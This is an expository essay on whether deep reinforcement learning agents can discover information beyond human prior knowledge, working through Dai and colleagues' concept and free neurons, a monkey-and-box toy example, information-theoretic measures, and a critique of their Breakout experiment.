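# Whether deep reinforcement learning agents can discover useful information beyond human prior knowledge

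## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. Such agents play some games better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play* that human players now study AlphaGo's games for ideas.

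People who study an agent this way assume that they can learn something from it. A network trained only to win could pick up facts about the game that no player had noticed, or it may have found only a faster route to what players already knew. Telling these cases apart requires defining some terms, including "human prior knowledge", and explaining where an agent could get information that people lack.

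### How an agent learns

*Interpreting a deep reinforcement learning model with conceptual embedding and performance analysis* (Dai, Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy problem small enough to work by hand. A machine offers a monkey a box with a red, a green and a blue light. In each round either all the lights are off or exactly two are on, and the four patterns are equally likely at the start. When red and green are on, the box holds a banana, and opening it earns a reward of 1. Opening it on any other pattern gives the monkey an electric shock, which counts as a reward of −1, and the same pattern comes up again. Leaving the box shut earns 0. After the monkey gets a banana or leaves the box shut, the machine picks a new pattern at random.

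This is the whole reinforcement learning loop. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the action affects what comes next. The lights are the observation. The monkey's policy is its rule for choosing an action from the lights, and the best policy is to open the box on red and green and otherwise leave it alone. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Here each round of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Under the best policy the monkey gets a banana in one round out of four, so the expected return is 0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 2.5. A monkey that opens every box gets stuck on a bad pattern, and its return can fall to −10.

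An agent can find the best policy by estimating, for each observation and action, the return it should expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. This estimate is the Q-value. Leaving the box shut is worth 2.25 on every pattern. Opening it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 on red and green, and 1.025 on the other patterns. An agent that has learned these values can choose the action with the larger one.

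A video game has too many possible screens to list in a table, as we could with the four light patterns, so the deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such a network to estimate future reward from raw pixels. The policy is as simple as the monkey's. The DQN selects the action with the largest predicted Q-value (*Back to Basics*, 2018). In Breakout, where the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, a well-trained DQN should give "left" the highest value when the ball is coming down to the left of the paddle.

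The network's hidden layers lie between the pixels and the Q-values. The numbers they compute from an observation, which the network uses to score the actions, are its latent representation of that observation. For the monkey's box, one number would be enough: 1 when red and green are on, 0 otherwise. The network can learn that this combination matters from the shocks and bananas alone. A colour frame of Breakout contains about 100,000 numbers, and the hidden layers of a network that plays it reduce them to a much smaller set that a person usually can't interpret.

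### Why leave part of the network free

Dai and colleagues aim to make such networks explainable. They train some hidden units, called concept neurons, to match quantities that people have named in advance, such as the horizontal distance between ball and paddle. They also include free neurons, which have no assigned meaning and are trained only on the task.

Dai and colleagues give another reason for including free neurons, which would be a nuisance if explanation were the only aim. Human prior knowledge is often incomplete, they write, so agents are needed to explore for more useful information and rules of action, which "can help us improve our knowledge in turn." They also object that methods that explain an agent with a predefined causal model cannot discover causal factors the model's designers did not know. They hope the free neurons will provide complementary information, meaning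 task-relevant information that the human-specified concepts do not already carry.

The paper is about interpretability, mentions this motive in one sentence, and leaves the question largely open. In its Breakout experiment, one free neuron alongside two human concepts was associated with a somewhat higher score, and the paper calls for research into how free neurons learn unknown complementary concepts. The sentence about the motive also combines two hopes, that an agent will find something valuable and that people will learn what it found. An agent might use such a discovery for years without anyone learning what it was.

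### Three meanings of "beyond human prior knowledge"

In an experiment like this one, "prior knowledge" can mean just the list of concepts that the designers built into the network. An agent goes beyond that list if it uses relevant information the list lacks, even if people already know that information. For example, the horizontal and vertical distances between ball and paddle leave out how far the ball is from the side wall. A network that recovered this distance would have gone beyond its given concepts, although human players can already see where the wall is. To show that an agent has gone beyond the list, an experimenter compares an agent confined to the listed concepts with an otherwise identical agent that also has a free channel, and then checks that the improvement comes through that channel and not, for instance, from easier training.

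A claim that no person knew the thing is much harder to support. It requires a comparison with the best of the human record, including expert games, the literature and the judgement of specialists. Even a thorough search leaves some doubt, since experts know things they have never written down. The experimenter also has to show that the new information is correct, or at least that it helps, because a move that no master has played may simply be bad. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) apply this requirement when they search the chess program AlphaZero for new concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps to solve a task, with everything irrelevant removed, and they test whether another agent can learn and use it.

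A further claim is that people could not grasp the information even with help. One successful lesson would refute this, but a failed lesson proves little, since the teacher may have been poor, the time short or the pupils badly chosen. A convincing case would need able pupils to fail repeatedly under different teaching methods, with knowledge already shown to be real. Schut and colleagues separate this claim from the claim of novelty. They conclude that AlphaZero may hold knowledge beyond what people have, but not beyond what people can learn, and they cite four grandmasters whose performance improved on positions chosen to illustrate its concepts.

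Each of these claims is stronger than the one before. If people cannot grasp something, nobody knew it, and if nobody knew it, no designer could have put it on the list. The reverse does not follow, so a higher score with a free neuron does not show whether the neuron holds anything new to people.

### What people represent and what machines represent

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the AlphaZero study, draws the problem as two overlapping sets, H for what humans represent and M for what a machine represents. Some of H lies outside M. For example, a chess program that receives only the board has no representation of an opponent's nerves. Some of M also lies outside H, and according to AIhub (2022), Kim placed AlphaGo's move 37 there in a 2022 talk. AlphaGo played the move in one of its games against Lee Sedol. Commentators found it very strange, and it changed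 the course of the game.

The target is M − H, Schut and colleagues' notation for the part of M outside H, because only there could people learn something they do not already know. Schut and colleagues say that most interpretability research looks at the overlap between M and H. That is reasonable for checking a machine's behaviour against familiar ideas, but a search that starts from human labels will mostly find things people had already labelled. In the abstract for the ICLR talk *Beyond interpretability*, Kim calls instead for a language in which people can learn from AI. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *Position* that such a language needs new words for the machine concepts people have yet to learn.

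The concepts that designers give a network are a small part of H, so a free neuron can represent something that is missing from their list but still well within H. The picture also does not show how much of M − H people could learn. Kim's programme is in effect a bet that they can learn much of it, which would expand H.

Describing knowledge as sets is also a simplification, because an item is either in a set or not, whereas *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) defines the agreement between two systems' representations as a matter of degree. Schut and colleagues also use "represents" and "knows" interchangeably, which they admit is rough.

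Superhuman play does not prove that M − H contains anything. Schut and colleagues list three possible origins for such play: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. They set computing power aside and count the other two as superhuman knowledge. The distinction is needed because older chess engines used human knowledge of the game and won by examining far more variations than a person can. All the chess knowledge in them could already have been in H.

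### Where an agent's information can come from

Plaat recalls being taught as a student that computers could never do something new because they are deterministic machines. If that were right, M − H would be empty, which raises the question of what goes into an agent.

Observations carry facts about the environment, and rewards show which of those facts matter. The monkey has to open some boxes to learn that red and green lights together mean a banana. An agent cannot use more computation to recover facts that its observations leave out. If the monkey sees only the red light, it cannot tell the banana pattern from red and blue, and Dai and colleagues calculate that the best achievable return drops from 2.5 to 0. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the general limit that processing observations and background information cannot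 produce more information about an unknown outside mechanism than those inputs contained.

AlphaZero, a chess agent that learns by self-play, studies no human games. The positions it observes arise from its own moves, and its reward is the result of the game, which the rules determine. Its training also uses random numbers, but these contain no information about chess. Whatever it learns about the game was therefore already implied by the rules.

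*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a problem for the standard measures of information. One of them, Kolmogorov complexity (K), is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. For a computation f applied to an input x, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant. The rules of chess and the AlphaZero training program are both short, so the finished network also has a short description, namely "run this program on these rules." A deterministic process also cannot increase Shannon information, which measures uncertainty. By both measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet its weights take up megabytes and encode a good deal about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces in different positions.

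This problem arises because both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the value of every chess position from the rules alone. People and machines have limited time, so for them, having a description of the AlphaZero algorithm is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of processor-hours.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the limit into account. Fix a time budget T. Among all the programs that run within T and assign probabilities to the data, find the one that minimises its own length plus the expected length of the data when encoded with its help:

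|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The length of the winning program, |P|, is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure an observer with that budget can extract. The other term measures what still looks random to that observer.

They tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Language models were trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. They soon mastered rule 15, which had little structure to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively noise to them. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, which suggests structure that was hard to extract. The rules are about equally short, and generating the data took the same amount of computation for each. So running a simple program can create structure worth learning, though it often does not. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity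 does not measure whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

The question of how computation can increase information predates AlphaZero. In *Information, Processes and Games*, Abramsky (2016) recalls an eminent physicist asking how this could happen when Shannon's theory forbids it, and admits that his answer at the time was not very convincing. His later view is that computation makes some information explicit and discards most of the rest. What counts as an increase also depends on what someone wants to know. Going from 3 × 5 to 15 is useful to someone who wants the product, while the reverse is useful to someone who wants the factors.

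He points out that logic raises the same question. The axioms of geometry imply every theorem that follows from them, but a mathematician who proves one still learns something. A self-play agent can make a discovery in this sense. People had the rules of chess for centuries without being able to work out everything that follows from them. If an agent finds a sound plan that no player had seen, the plan is new to players even though the rules implied it.

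Comparing an agent's findings to theorems overstates their reliability. A theorem comes with a proof that others can check, whereas a network outputs a number or a move, and the number can be wrong. Schut and colleagues mention work suggesting that small adversarial changes to the input may mislead AlphaZero. A plan taken from a network therefore needs testing, by deeper search or by play, before anyone calls it a discovery. The comparison also holds only where people can write down the rules completely, as they can for chess. No one has a complete set of rules for the human body. An agent that recommends treatments could draw unnoticed conclusions from existing data, but it would need new observations to learn facts on which those data have no bearing.

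## Measuring what a representation adds to human concepts

Information theory offers a way to say how much a set of concepts leaves out. Suppose someone watches the monkey follow its best policy, cannot see the lights, and has to guess each action. The entropy of the action, H(A), measures how uncertain that guess is. An action with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so rare actions are more surprising than common ones, and the entropy is the average surprise:

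H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a))

A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. If the monkey always did the same thing, the entropy would be 0.

Once the observer sees some feature C of the situation, such as whether the red light is on, the remaining uncertainty about the action is the conditional entropy H(A|C). This is the average of the action's entropy at each value of C, weighted by how often that value occurs. The reduction in uncertainty, H(A) − H(A|C), is the mutual information between the feature and the action, which is the number of bits the feature provides about the action.

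Dai and colleagues build their measures from these quantities. Observation information loss compares a representation V with the observation O from which the network computed it:

H(A|V) − H(A|O)

An agent with a fixed policy always responds to the same observation with the same action, so H(A|O) is 0 and the loss is just H(A|V). Completeness is the share of the uncertainty that a set of human concepts C removes:

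(H(A) − H(A|C)) / H(A)

The measure runs from 0, when the concepts C don't help predict the action A, to 1, when they determine it. If the concepts score below 1, Dai and colleagues call another set of factors X complementary when C and X together leave no uncertainty about the action, so that H(A|C,X) = 0. In their design, free neurons are meant to supply X.

The whole observation is always complementary, whatever the human concepts are, because it determines the action. Finding a complementary set is therefore interesting only if the set is much smaller than the observation or easier to read. Dai and colleagues call the factors causal, although entropy measures only how well one variable predicts another.

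### The monkey's box in bits

The box holds a banana only when its red and green lights are both on, which is one of four equally likely light patterns. Dai and colleagues describe the pattern with two binary factors, which amount to whether the red light is on and whether the green light is on. Together the factors identify the pattern, because the blue light is on exactly when only one of the other two is. They therefore determine the best action, so their joint completeness is 1.

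The red light alone determines the best action only when it is off, in which case the monkey should leave the box shut. If it is on, the pattern is equally likely to be red and green or red and blue, so the two actions are equally likely to be best, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty. Each case occurs half the time, so H(A|C) is 0.5 bits. Dai and colleagues take H(A) to be log₂ 2, or 1 bit, reasoning that someone who knows nothing about an agent should consider its actions equally likely. The completeness of the red light is then (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5, and the green light's is the same.

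Under the best policy, however, the monkey opens the box in only one round out of four. With the true frequencies,

H(A) = 0.25 × log₂ 4 + 0.75 × log₂(4/3) = 0.811 bits

and the completeness of the red light falls to (0.811 − 0.5)/0.811, or 0.38. The lower figure is the better one, because the assumed 1 bit gives the concepts credit for something they do not contain, namely how often the monkey opens boxes. A light that never changed would carry no information, yet it would score (1 − 0.811)/1 = 0.19. With the true frequencies it scores 0.

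The true frequencies also show that some of the information about the action is available only from both lights together. Red and green each provide 0.31 bits alone, which adds up to 0.62, but together they provide all 0.81, or 0.19 bits more. How much information green adds therefore depends on what the observer already has. It removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty for someone who cannot see red, and 0.5 bits for someone who can.

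This becomes extreme if the game is changed slightly so that the banana is in the box whenever the blue light is on, and the monkey can't see the blue light. The red light alone then provides no information about the right action, and neither does the green light, but together they determine it. An experimenter who tested a free neuron by itself could dismiss it as useless when it was informative only in combination with another.

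The opposite mistake is to conclude that information is unimportant because removing one source of it does no harm. Any two of the three lights determine the third, so a monkey that sees all three can do without any one of them, but not without two. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) makes the same point about a variable that appears twice: each copy is irrelevant given the other, but the two together are relevant. Similarly, if a free neuron duplicates a concept neuron, removing either one alone changes nothing, whether or not the information they share is important.

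### When merging observations costs nothing

The single number that is enough for the monkey, 1 for red and green and 0 otherwise, merges three patterns into one without lowering the monkey's return. Theorem 1 in Dai and colleagues' paper states the general rule that if all the observations a network maps to the same representation share the same best action, merging them does not lower the highest return an agent can reach. The agent can take the shared action whenever it meets that representation, and so act as it would with the full observation. The red light does not meet this condition because it merges the banana pattern with red and blue, which has a different best action.

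Dai and colleagues conclude that a more interpretable model need not perform worse. In principle, a network that used only human concepts could play perfectly if those concepts distinguished any two observations that require different actions. Adding free neurons would then not improve its choice of action.

The theorem is close to earlier work on state abstraction, which treats several situations as one so that an agent has less to learn. Jong and Stone call a variable "policy irrelevant" if some action is optimal whatever value the variable takes. Their condition is slightly weaker than Dai and colleagues' because when several actions tie for best, the merged situations need to share only one of them. In their example, a simulated taxi collects a passenger and delivers them to one of four places. The destination does not affect the best route to the passenger, but it matters once the passenger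 is in the taxi.

Jong and Stone also show that an agent may fail to learn a policy that the merged states can express. Their example is a tiny game with two variables, X and Y, and two actions, "solid" and "dashed". When X is 0, solid earns nothing immediately but leads to a state where the agent goes on to collect 3. Dashed earns 1 immediately but leads to a state where the agent can collect at most 1 more, so solid is better by 3 to 2. X is 1 in both of these later states, which differ only in Y, and dashed is a best action in both. An agent that ignores Y could therefore play perfectly by choosing solid and then dashed. But if it has to learn by trial and error, both actions seem to lead to the same state, so it learns to choose dashed for the extra immediate reward.

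In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare five kinds of abstraction by what the merged states share. If the states agree on the value of every action under optimal play, Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind the DQN, converges to the best policy. If they agree only on the best action and its value, Q-learning may not converge, although planning with a known model still finds the best policy. If they agree only on the best action, as in Theorem 1, both methods can produce a worse policy. In one example, a grid world with four variables, horizontal position is enough to specify the best action, but standard planning that uses only this variable gives a policy that is not optimal in the full world.

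The monkey's box avoids the problem because its three patterns without a banana have the same Q-values, so an agent can learn from the single number. In a larger game, observations that share a best action may have different Q-values, so a free neuron could be valuable without making the best action more predictable. In Breakout, for example, the distance from the ball to the side wall might improve a DQN's estimates of future reward on screens where the human concepts already make the best move clear. Completeness would not reflect that improvement, even if training went badly without the neuron.

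### What a bit is worth

In the completeness formula, A is the agent's action, and the agent may play badly. For example, a monkey that opens the box exactly when the blue light is on soon gets stuck on a bad pattern, and its expected return is about −9.1. The completeness of that one concept is still a perfect 1, because the blue light determines the monkey's action. Completeness computed from the agent's actions therefore measures how well the concepts explain its behaviour. To measure whether the concepts are sufficient for good play, A has to be the best action, as it is in Theorem 1 and the box example, but nobody knows the best action for every screen in a game like Breakout.

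Bits do not measure return, even when the best actions are known. The red light has a completeness of 0.38, but seeing only this light does not increase the monkey's return, because the bananas and shocks from opening the box on red at best cancel out. Suppose that a shock gives a reward of −0.01 instead of −1 and that the machine picks a new pattern after every choice. The best action on each pattern does not change, so every entropy stays the same, but the monkey can now open the box whenever it sees red and collect 2.475 out of a possible 2.5.

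Comparing four things the monkey might see in the original game, with completeness calculated from the true frequencies, shows how far the measures can diverge:

| What the monkey sees | Bits about the pattern | Bits about the best action | Completeness | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0 |
| One number: 1 for red and green, otherwise 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 2.5 |
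| Red and green lights | 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 2.5 |

The red light provides more information about the pattern than the single number does, but it is useless. This matters in practice because some researchers train representations by maximising mutual information. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied several popular versions of this method in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* They found that, under assumptions they describe as mild and common, two of these versions can produce representations from which no agent could recover the best policy. They supported the theory with experiments on a simulated game.

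Decision analysts, following Ronald Howard, define the value of information as the expected payoff of the best decision made with the information minus that of the best decision made without it. For the monkey, the green light is worth 2.5 if the monkey can already see the red light, and nothing if it can see no other light. Similarly, a free neuron is worth the best return an agent can achieve with the concepts and the neuron minus the best return it can achieve with the concepts alone. This measure comes closest to the word "useful" in the question about free neurons. It is hard to obtain because a trained agent's score measures only what that agent achieved, and a better agent might exist. Dai and colleagues leave open how to guarantee that an estimate based on such scores is close to the true maximum.

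The value of information depends on the decision it informs, but one source can be at least as useful as another for every decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if it lets a decision-maker do at least as well whatever the stakes. Blackwell's theorem gives an equivalent test, which *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) restates for information channels. One channel is more informative than another if and only if someone could reproduce the second channel's output by processing the output of the first, possibly adding random noise.

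By this test, the red and green lights together are at least as good as the single number, because anyone who sees the lights can work out the number. The red light alone and the number are not comparable, because the number is better for this box but the red light would be better for a box that paid whenever red was on. Measuring mutual information in bits cannot replace the test. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017) discusses pairs of channels in which one carries at least as much mutual information as the other for every distribution of inputs but is still worse for some decision.

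*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) uses Blackwell's comparison to define unique information, which one source has and another lacks. This definition is too narrow to cover what a free neuron should supply, because complementary information also has to include what can be learned only from both sources together. For example, the red and green lights are related to the best action in the same way, so neither is a better guide to it and neither has unique information about it. Yet adding either light to the other raises the best return from 0 to 2.5.

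### What computation can add

A free neuron can add to the concepts, but in Shannon's sense it cannot add to the observation. The data processing inequality states that for any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y. Anyone who has X can calculate t(X), so no prediction based on t(X) is out of reach for someone who has X and enough time. A neuron's output and the human concepts are both functions of the screen. The concepts throw most of the screen away, which is why a neuron can still hold something they lack.

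Shannon's measure of information does not account for the computation needed to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, these contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could break the code. But they are close to worthless to a reader who cannot break it. Decrypting the messages gives that reader almost all of their usable information, even though it adds none by Shannon's measure.

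Xu and colleagues make the reader part of the definition. They choose a set of allowed predictors, the family 𝒱, which might contain all linear models or all networks of a certain size. The 𝒱-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve:

H_𝒱(Y|X) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[log 1/f(Y|X)]

The usable information from X to Y is the amount by which access to X reduces the 𝒱-entropy of Y, where 𝒱 is the family of allowed predictors. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

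In the monkey's box example, if a reader can use only one input to predict the action, the best of the three lights gives it 0.31 bits of information. Adding a number that is 1 only when the red and green lights are both on lets the reader use that number instead and get all 0.81 bits. Computing the number therefore creates 0.5 bits of usable information, even though the lights already determined its value. A reader that could combine two lights would gain nothing from the added number.

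*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that fits the free-neuron question more directly, the information in Z about Y that a reader can use beyond what another variable W provides. Take Z to be the free neuron, Y the best action and W the human concepts, and the result is

H_𝒱(Y|W) − H_𝒱(Y|W,Z)

How much a neuron adds can depend on W, the information the reader already has. If W is the whole observation and the reader has unlimited computing power, the neuron adds nothing. It may still add a great deal for a reader with less computing power, because the network has already done computations that the reader could not do.

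Finzi and colleagues give an extreme example of this dependence on the observer. A strong pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Someone with the seed can predict the output perfectly, but it looks like pure noise to anyone else with realistic computing time. They also give a more encouraging example, Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, producing patterns that move and interact in regular ways. An observer that cannot simulate every cell predicts better by learning the kinds of object that appear and how they behave, even though the rules are defined only for cells. One would hope to find concepts of this sort in a free neuron.

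Restricting the reader also helps with estimation. Dai and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities in their formulas by counting how often each observation and action occur together. Counting works for four light patterns. In Breakout, a neuron's exact output may never repeat, so each value occurs with only one action. The estimated conditional entropy is then 0, even for a neuron that produces random noise. For Breakout, they instead estimated completeness from how much the agent's actions changed when they disturbed each neuron.

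Xu and colleagues prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information as long as the family of predictors is not too complex. For typical families, quadrupling the sample halves the error bound. If the family consists of linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian error, usable information is the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains. An experimenter could therefore start by regressing the quantity of interest on the concepts, adding the free neuron, and measuring the improvement on new data. The family may miss a real relationship if it is too simple and will fit noise in the sample if it is too rich.

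The regression shares some limits with the entropy measures. It does not measure how much the improvement adds to the agent's return. It also assumes that the concept neurons carry only the information in their labels, though they may carry more, a problem known as leakage. The choice of family also affects what a positive result means. If a free neuron improves a linear reader's predictions, it may only be combining two human concepts in a way that a linear reader cannot, as the single number does with the red and green lights. Repeating the test with a more powerful reader would help distinguish this case from one in which the concepts lack the information altogether.

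In terms of usable information, people could not grasp something if it would not improve the accuracy of any predictor in the human family. No one can specify that family, which differs between a novice and a grandmaster and grows with training, so researchers have to find out what people can grasp by teaching them and testing what they can do afterwards.

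## The Breakout experiment with two human concepts and one free neuron

To test a free neuron in Breakout, Dai and colleagues first trained agents on the positions of the ball and paddle to find out how much each piece of information helped. They then trained a network on the screen image, with two neurons tied to human concepts and one left free. This network scored somewhat higher than an agent that received only the two concepts, but it is much less clear whether the free neuron caused the difference.

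### From classifiers to agents

The division into concept neurons and free neurons comes from earlier work by the same lead author, Yinglong Dai. In *Conceptual Alignment Deep Neural Networks*, Dai, Wang and Li (2018) applied it to networks that classify objects. These networks can be very accurate, but the features they extract usually don't match human knowledge, which is a problem in fields like medical diagnosis. Dai, Wang and Li therefore tied some hidden neurons to human concepts and left the rest free, and both kinds contributed to the classification.

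The constrained networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Dai, Wang and Li also found that the free neurons sometimes learned concepts that matched human knowledge. So the first evidence was that free neurons can rediscover concepts people had already named.

Unlike a classifier, which learns from correct answers, an agent learns only from its reward. For agents, Dai and colleagues proposed placing concept neurons at several depths in a network, mainly in the later layers, where they expected to find abstract features such as strategic targets, but the Breakout network has only one such layer.

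### Three sets of coordinates

Breakout has a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels, and the player can do nothing, launch the ball, move right or move left. For the first stage, Dai and colleagues replaced the screen with a few numbers. Some agents received the coordinates of the ball, x₁ and y₁, and of the paddle, x₂ and y₂. Others received only the relative positions, d₁ = x₂ − x₁ and d₂ = y₂ − y₁, or only the horizontal distance d₁. Zeros filled the unused inputs so that every agent had four. The researchers used DQN agents and merged ten training runs for each kind of observation.

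| What the agent receives | What is missing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of ball and paddle | The bricks | About 400 |
| Horizontal and vertical distance between ball and paddle | The bricks and the distance to the side walls | About 325 |
| Horizontal distance only | The bricks, the distance to the side walls and the height of the ball | About 60 |

The paddle slides along a fixed line, so y₂ never changes and d₂ is the ball's height above the paddle. Replacing the coordinates with relative positions therefore loses only the ball's horizontal position on the screen, which matters near the edges. Suppose the ball is 20 pixels to the left of the paddle and moving left. It will keep going if it is in the middle of the screen but bounce back if it is next to the wall, even though d₁ and d₂ are the same in both cases.

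An agent that has only d₁ also can't tell whether the ball is about to reach the paddle or is still among the bricks. Dai and colleagues suggest that its best policy may be to always reduce the horizontal distance. As a baseline, they wrote a simple agent that follows this rule, moving left when the ball is to the left and right when it is to the right.

The ball's height and its distance from the walls are each a single number, but losing the height lowered the score by about 265 points and losing the distance lowered it by about 75. These differences are estimates of the value of each piece of information, in points.

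The best possible scores are rough estimates. Better agents may exist, so Dai and colleagues write that the scores are at least 400, 325 and 60. They treat these figures as approximate maximums only by assuming that their DQN agents found the best policies. They also assume that the four coordinates contain everything on the screen that matters, because the agent that received them matched the score published for the DQN in 2015. That is doubtful, because matching one earlier program does not show that a higher score is impossible. The coordinates also leave out the bricks, which affect where the ball rebounds and where points remain to be won.

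### A screen, two concepts and a free neuron

In the second stage, the agent had to find the ball itself. Dai and colleagues shrank each frame to an 80-by-80 greyscale image and fed its 6,400 values into three fully connected layers, which they call the recognition part. These layers lead to a bottleneck of three neurons. Three more layers, the decision part, turn the three neurons' outputs into a Q-value for each of the four actions.

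Two of the three bottleneck neurons are concept neurons. During training, a hand-written function located the ball and paddle in the image and calculated the true d₁ and d₂. Dai and colleagues then added the concept neurons' mean squared error to the error that the network was trained to reduce. For a single frame, the total is

L = L_Q + ½[(d̃₁ − d₁)² + (d̃₂ − d₂)²]

where d̃₁ and d̃₂ are the outputs of the concept neurons. L_Q is the usual DQN error, which compares the Q-value the network predicted with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next screen.

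The free neuron has no target, so only L_Q affects it, and training moves it in whatever direction improves the predicted Q-values. Both terms affect the concept neurons. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives a similar formula with a coefficient, λ, that sets how much accurate concepts count relative to reward. Dai and colleagues report no such weight. The weight matters because a concept neuron with a weak penalty can drift away from its label towards anything else that helps the agent score.

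The decision part gets all its information through those three neurons. If the free neuron gave the ball's horizontal position, the decision part could combine it with d₁ and d₂ to recover all the coordinates. In principle, one free neuron would then be enough to raise the score from 325 to 400.

The network scored about 350, which closes a third of that gap. Dai and colleagues conclude that the free neuron could provide extra information that raises the best achievable score, but they acknowledge that it did not extract all the missing information.

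Without embedded concepts, the same architecture usually failed to learn an effective policy. The network apparently needed the human concepts before it could learn much, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that agents will discover things by themselves. But the failure may have more to do with this particular network than with agents in general. Mnih and colleagues' original DQN learned Breakout from pixels without any human concepts, and unlike this network, it did not have to compress the whole screen into three numbers.

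The failure also suggests that training on human concepts can raise a score simply by making learning easier. *Learning to Explain* (Ji et al., 2025) reports a related effect in Atari games. Agents trained both to score well and to produce explanations that agreed with human annotations learned better policies than their black-box counterparts.

### The noise test

To find out how much each kind of neuron mattered, Dai and colleagues added normally distributed noise, N(0, 0.1), to the neurons' outputs in a well-trained network and compared the actions it chose with and without the noise. Averaged over ten groups of 1,000 steps, the difference in action was 0.7099 for the concept neurons and 0.0013 for the free neuron. They infer that the concept neurons almost dominate the agent's decisions and have extracted most of the information it needs.

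The ten published rows look more like running totals than separate tests. The last row matches 7,099 out of 9,999 for the concept neurons and 12 out of 9,999 for the free neuron. The earlier rows fit the same pattern at 1,000-step intervals, except for the third, which repeats the second. This reading hardly affects the averages, but it means the rows describe one long test and don't show how much the result would vary between independent tests. If each changed action counts as 1, noise in the free neuron changed about 12 in 10,000 decisions.

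Dai and colleagues then divided each average by the sum of the two:

0.7099 / (0.7099 + 0.0013) = 0.9982

The same calculation gives 0.0018 for the free neuron. The paper presents these figures as estimates of completeness, the share of the uncertainty about the action that a set of factors removes. But the calculation makes the two figures add up to 1 whatever the network does. If noise in either kind of neuron changed one action in a thousand, each kind would score 0.5.

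Real completeness values need not add up to 1. The red and green lights on the monkey's box score 0.38 each but 1 together. In the Breakout network, the joint completeness of the three neurons is 1 by design, because nothing else reaches the decision part. It remains unknown how well the two human concepts would predict the action without the free neuron. An experimenter could estimate this by training a separate model to predict the agent's actions from the true d₁ and d₂, then testing it on new games.

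### How such a weak neuron could raise the score

The two results are hard to reconcile at first sight, because the extra 25 points supposedly came from a neuron that the agent barely seems to use.

The neuron may matter only at rare moments. The average in the noise test gives every step the same weight, but many steps in Breakout make little difference. The paddle can be almost anywhere while the ball is rising, but a single wrong move can lose the ball when it comes off a side wall just above the paddle. A neuron that affected only such critical moments could be worth many points. If the published rows are running totals, the changes in action did come in clusters, with four in the second thousand steps and none between steps 6,000 and 9,000, but a dozen changes are too few to support a strong conclusion. Dai and colleagues measured how often the action changed, but did not report how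 far the score fell when they disturbed the free neuron.

The neuron could also help the agent learn without affecting its choices much. Anything that raises or lowers all four Q-values by the same amount leaves the agent's choice unchanged. The number of bricks left might work this way, since it affects how many points remain to be won whatever the agent does next. Noise in a neuron that tracked the bricks would change few actions. But the neuron would make the predicted Q-values more accurate, and because a DQN learns partly from its own predictions, the policy might improve. Measuring how much the Q-values change under noise would test this explanation. Dai and colleagues discuss that measure but report only changes in action.

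The size of the noise is also a problem, because the training labels tie the concept neurons to the scale of d₁ and d₂, but nothing fixes the scale of the free neuron. Suppose the free neuron outputs 0 when the ball is in the left half of the screen and 10 when it is in the right half. The agent could rely on it heavily, and noise of around 0.1 would not obscure the difference.

A good player keeps the paddle under the ball, where d₁ is close to zero and a small error can turn "left" into "right". Noise in the concept neurons would then change many actions, often harmlessly, so the test may exaggerate the importance of the concepts while understating that of the free neuron.

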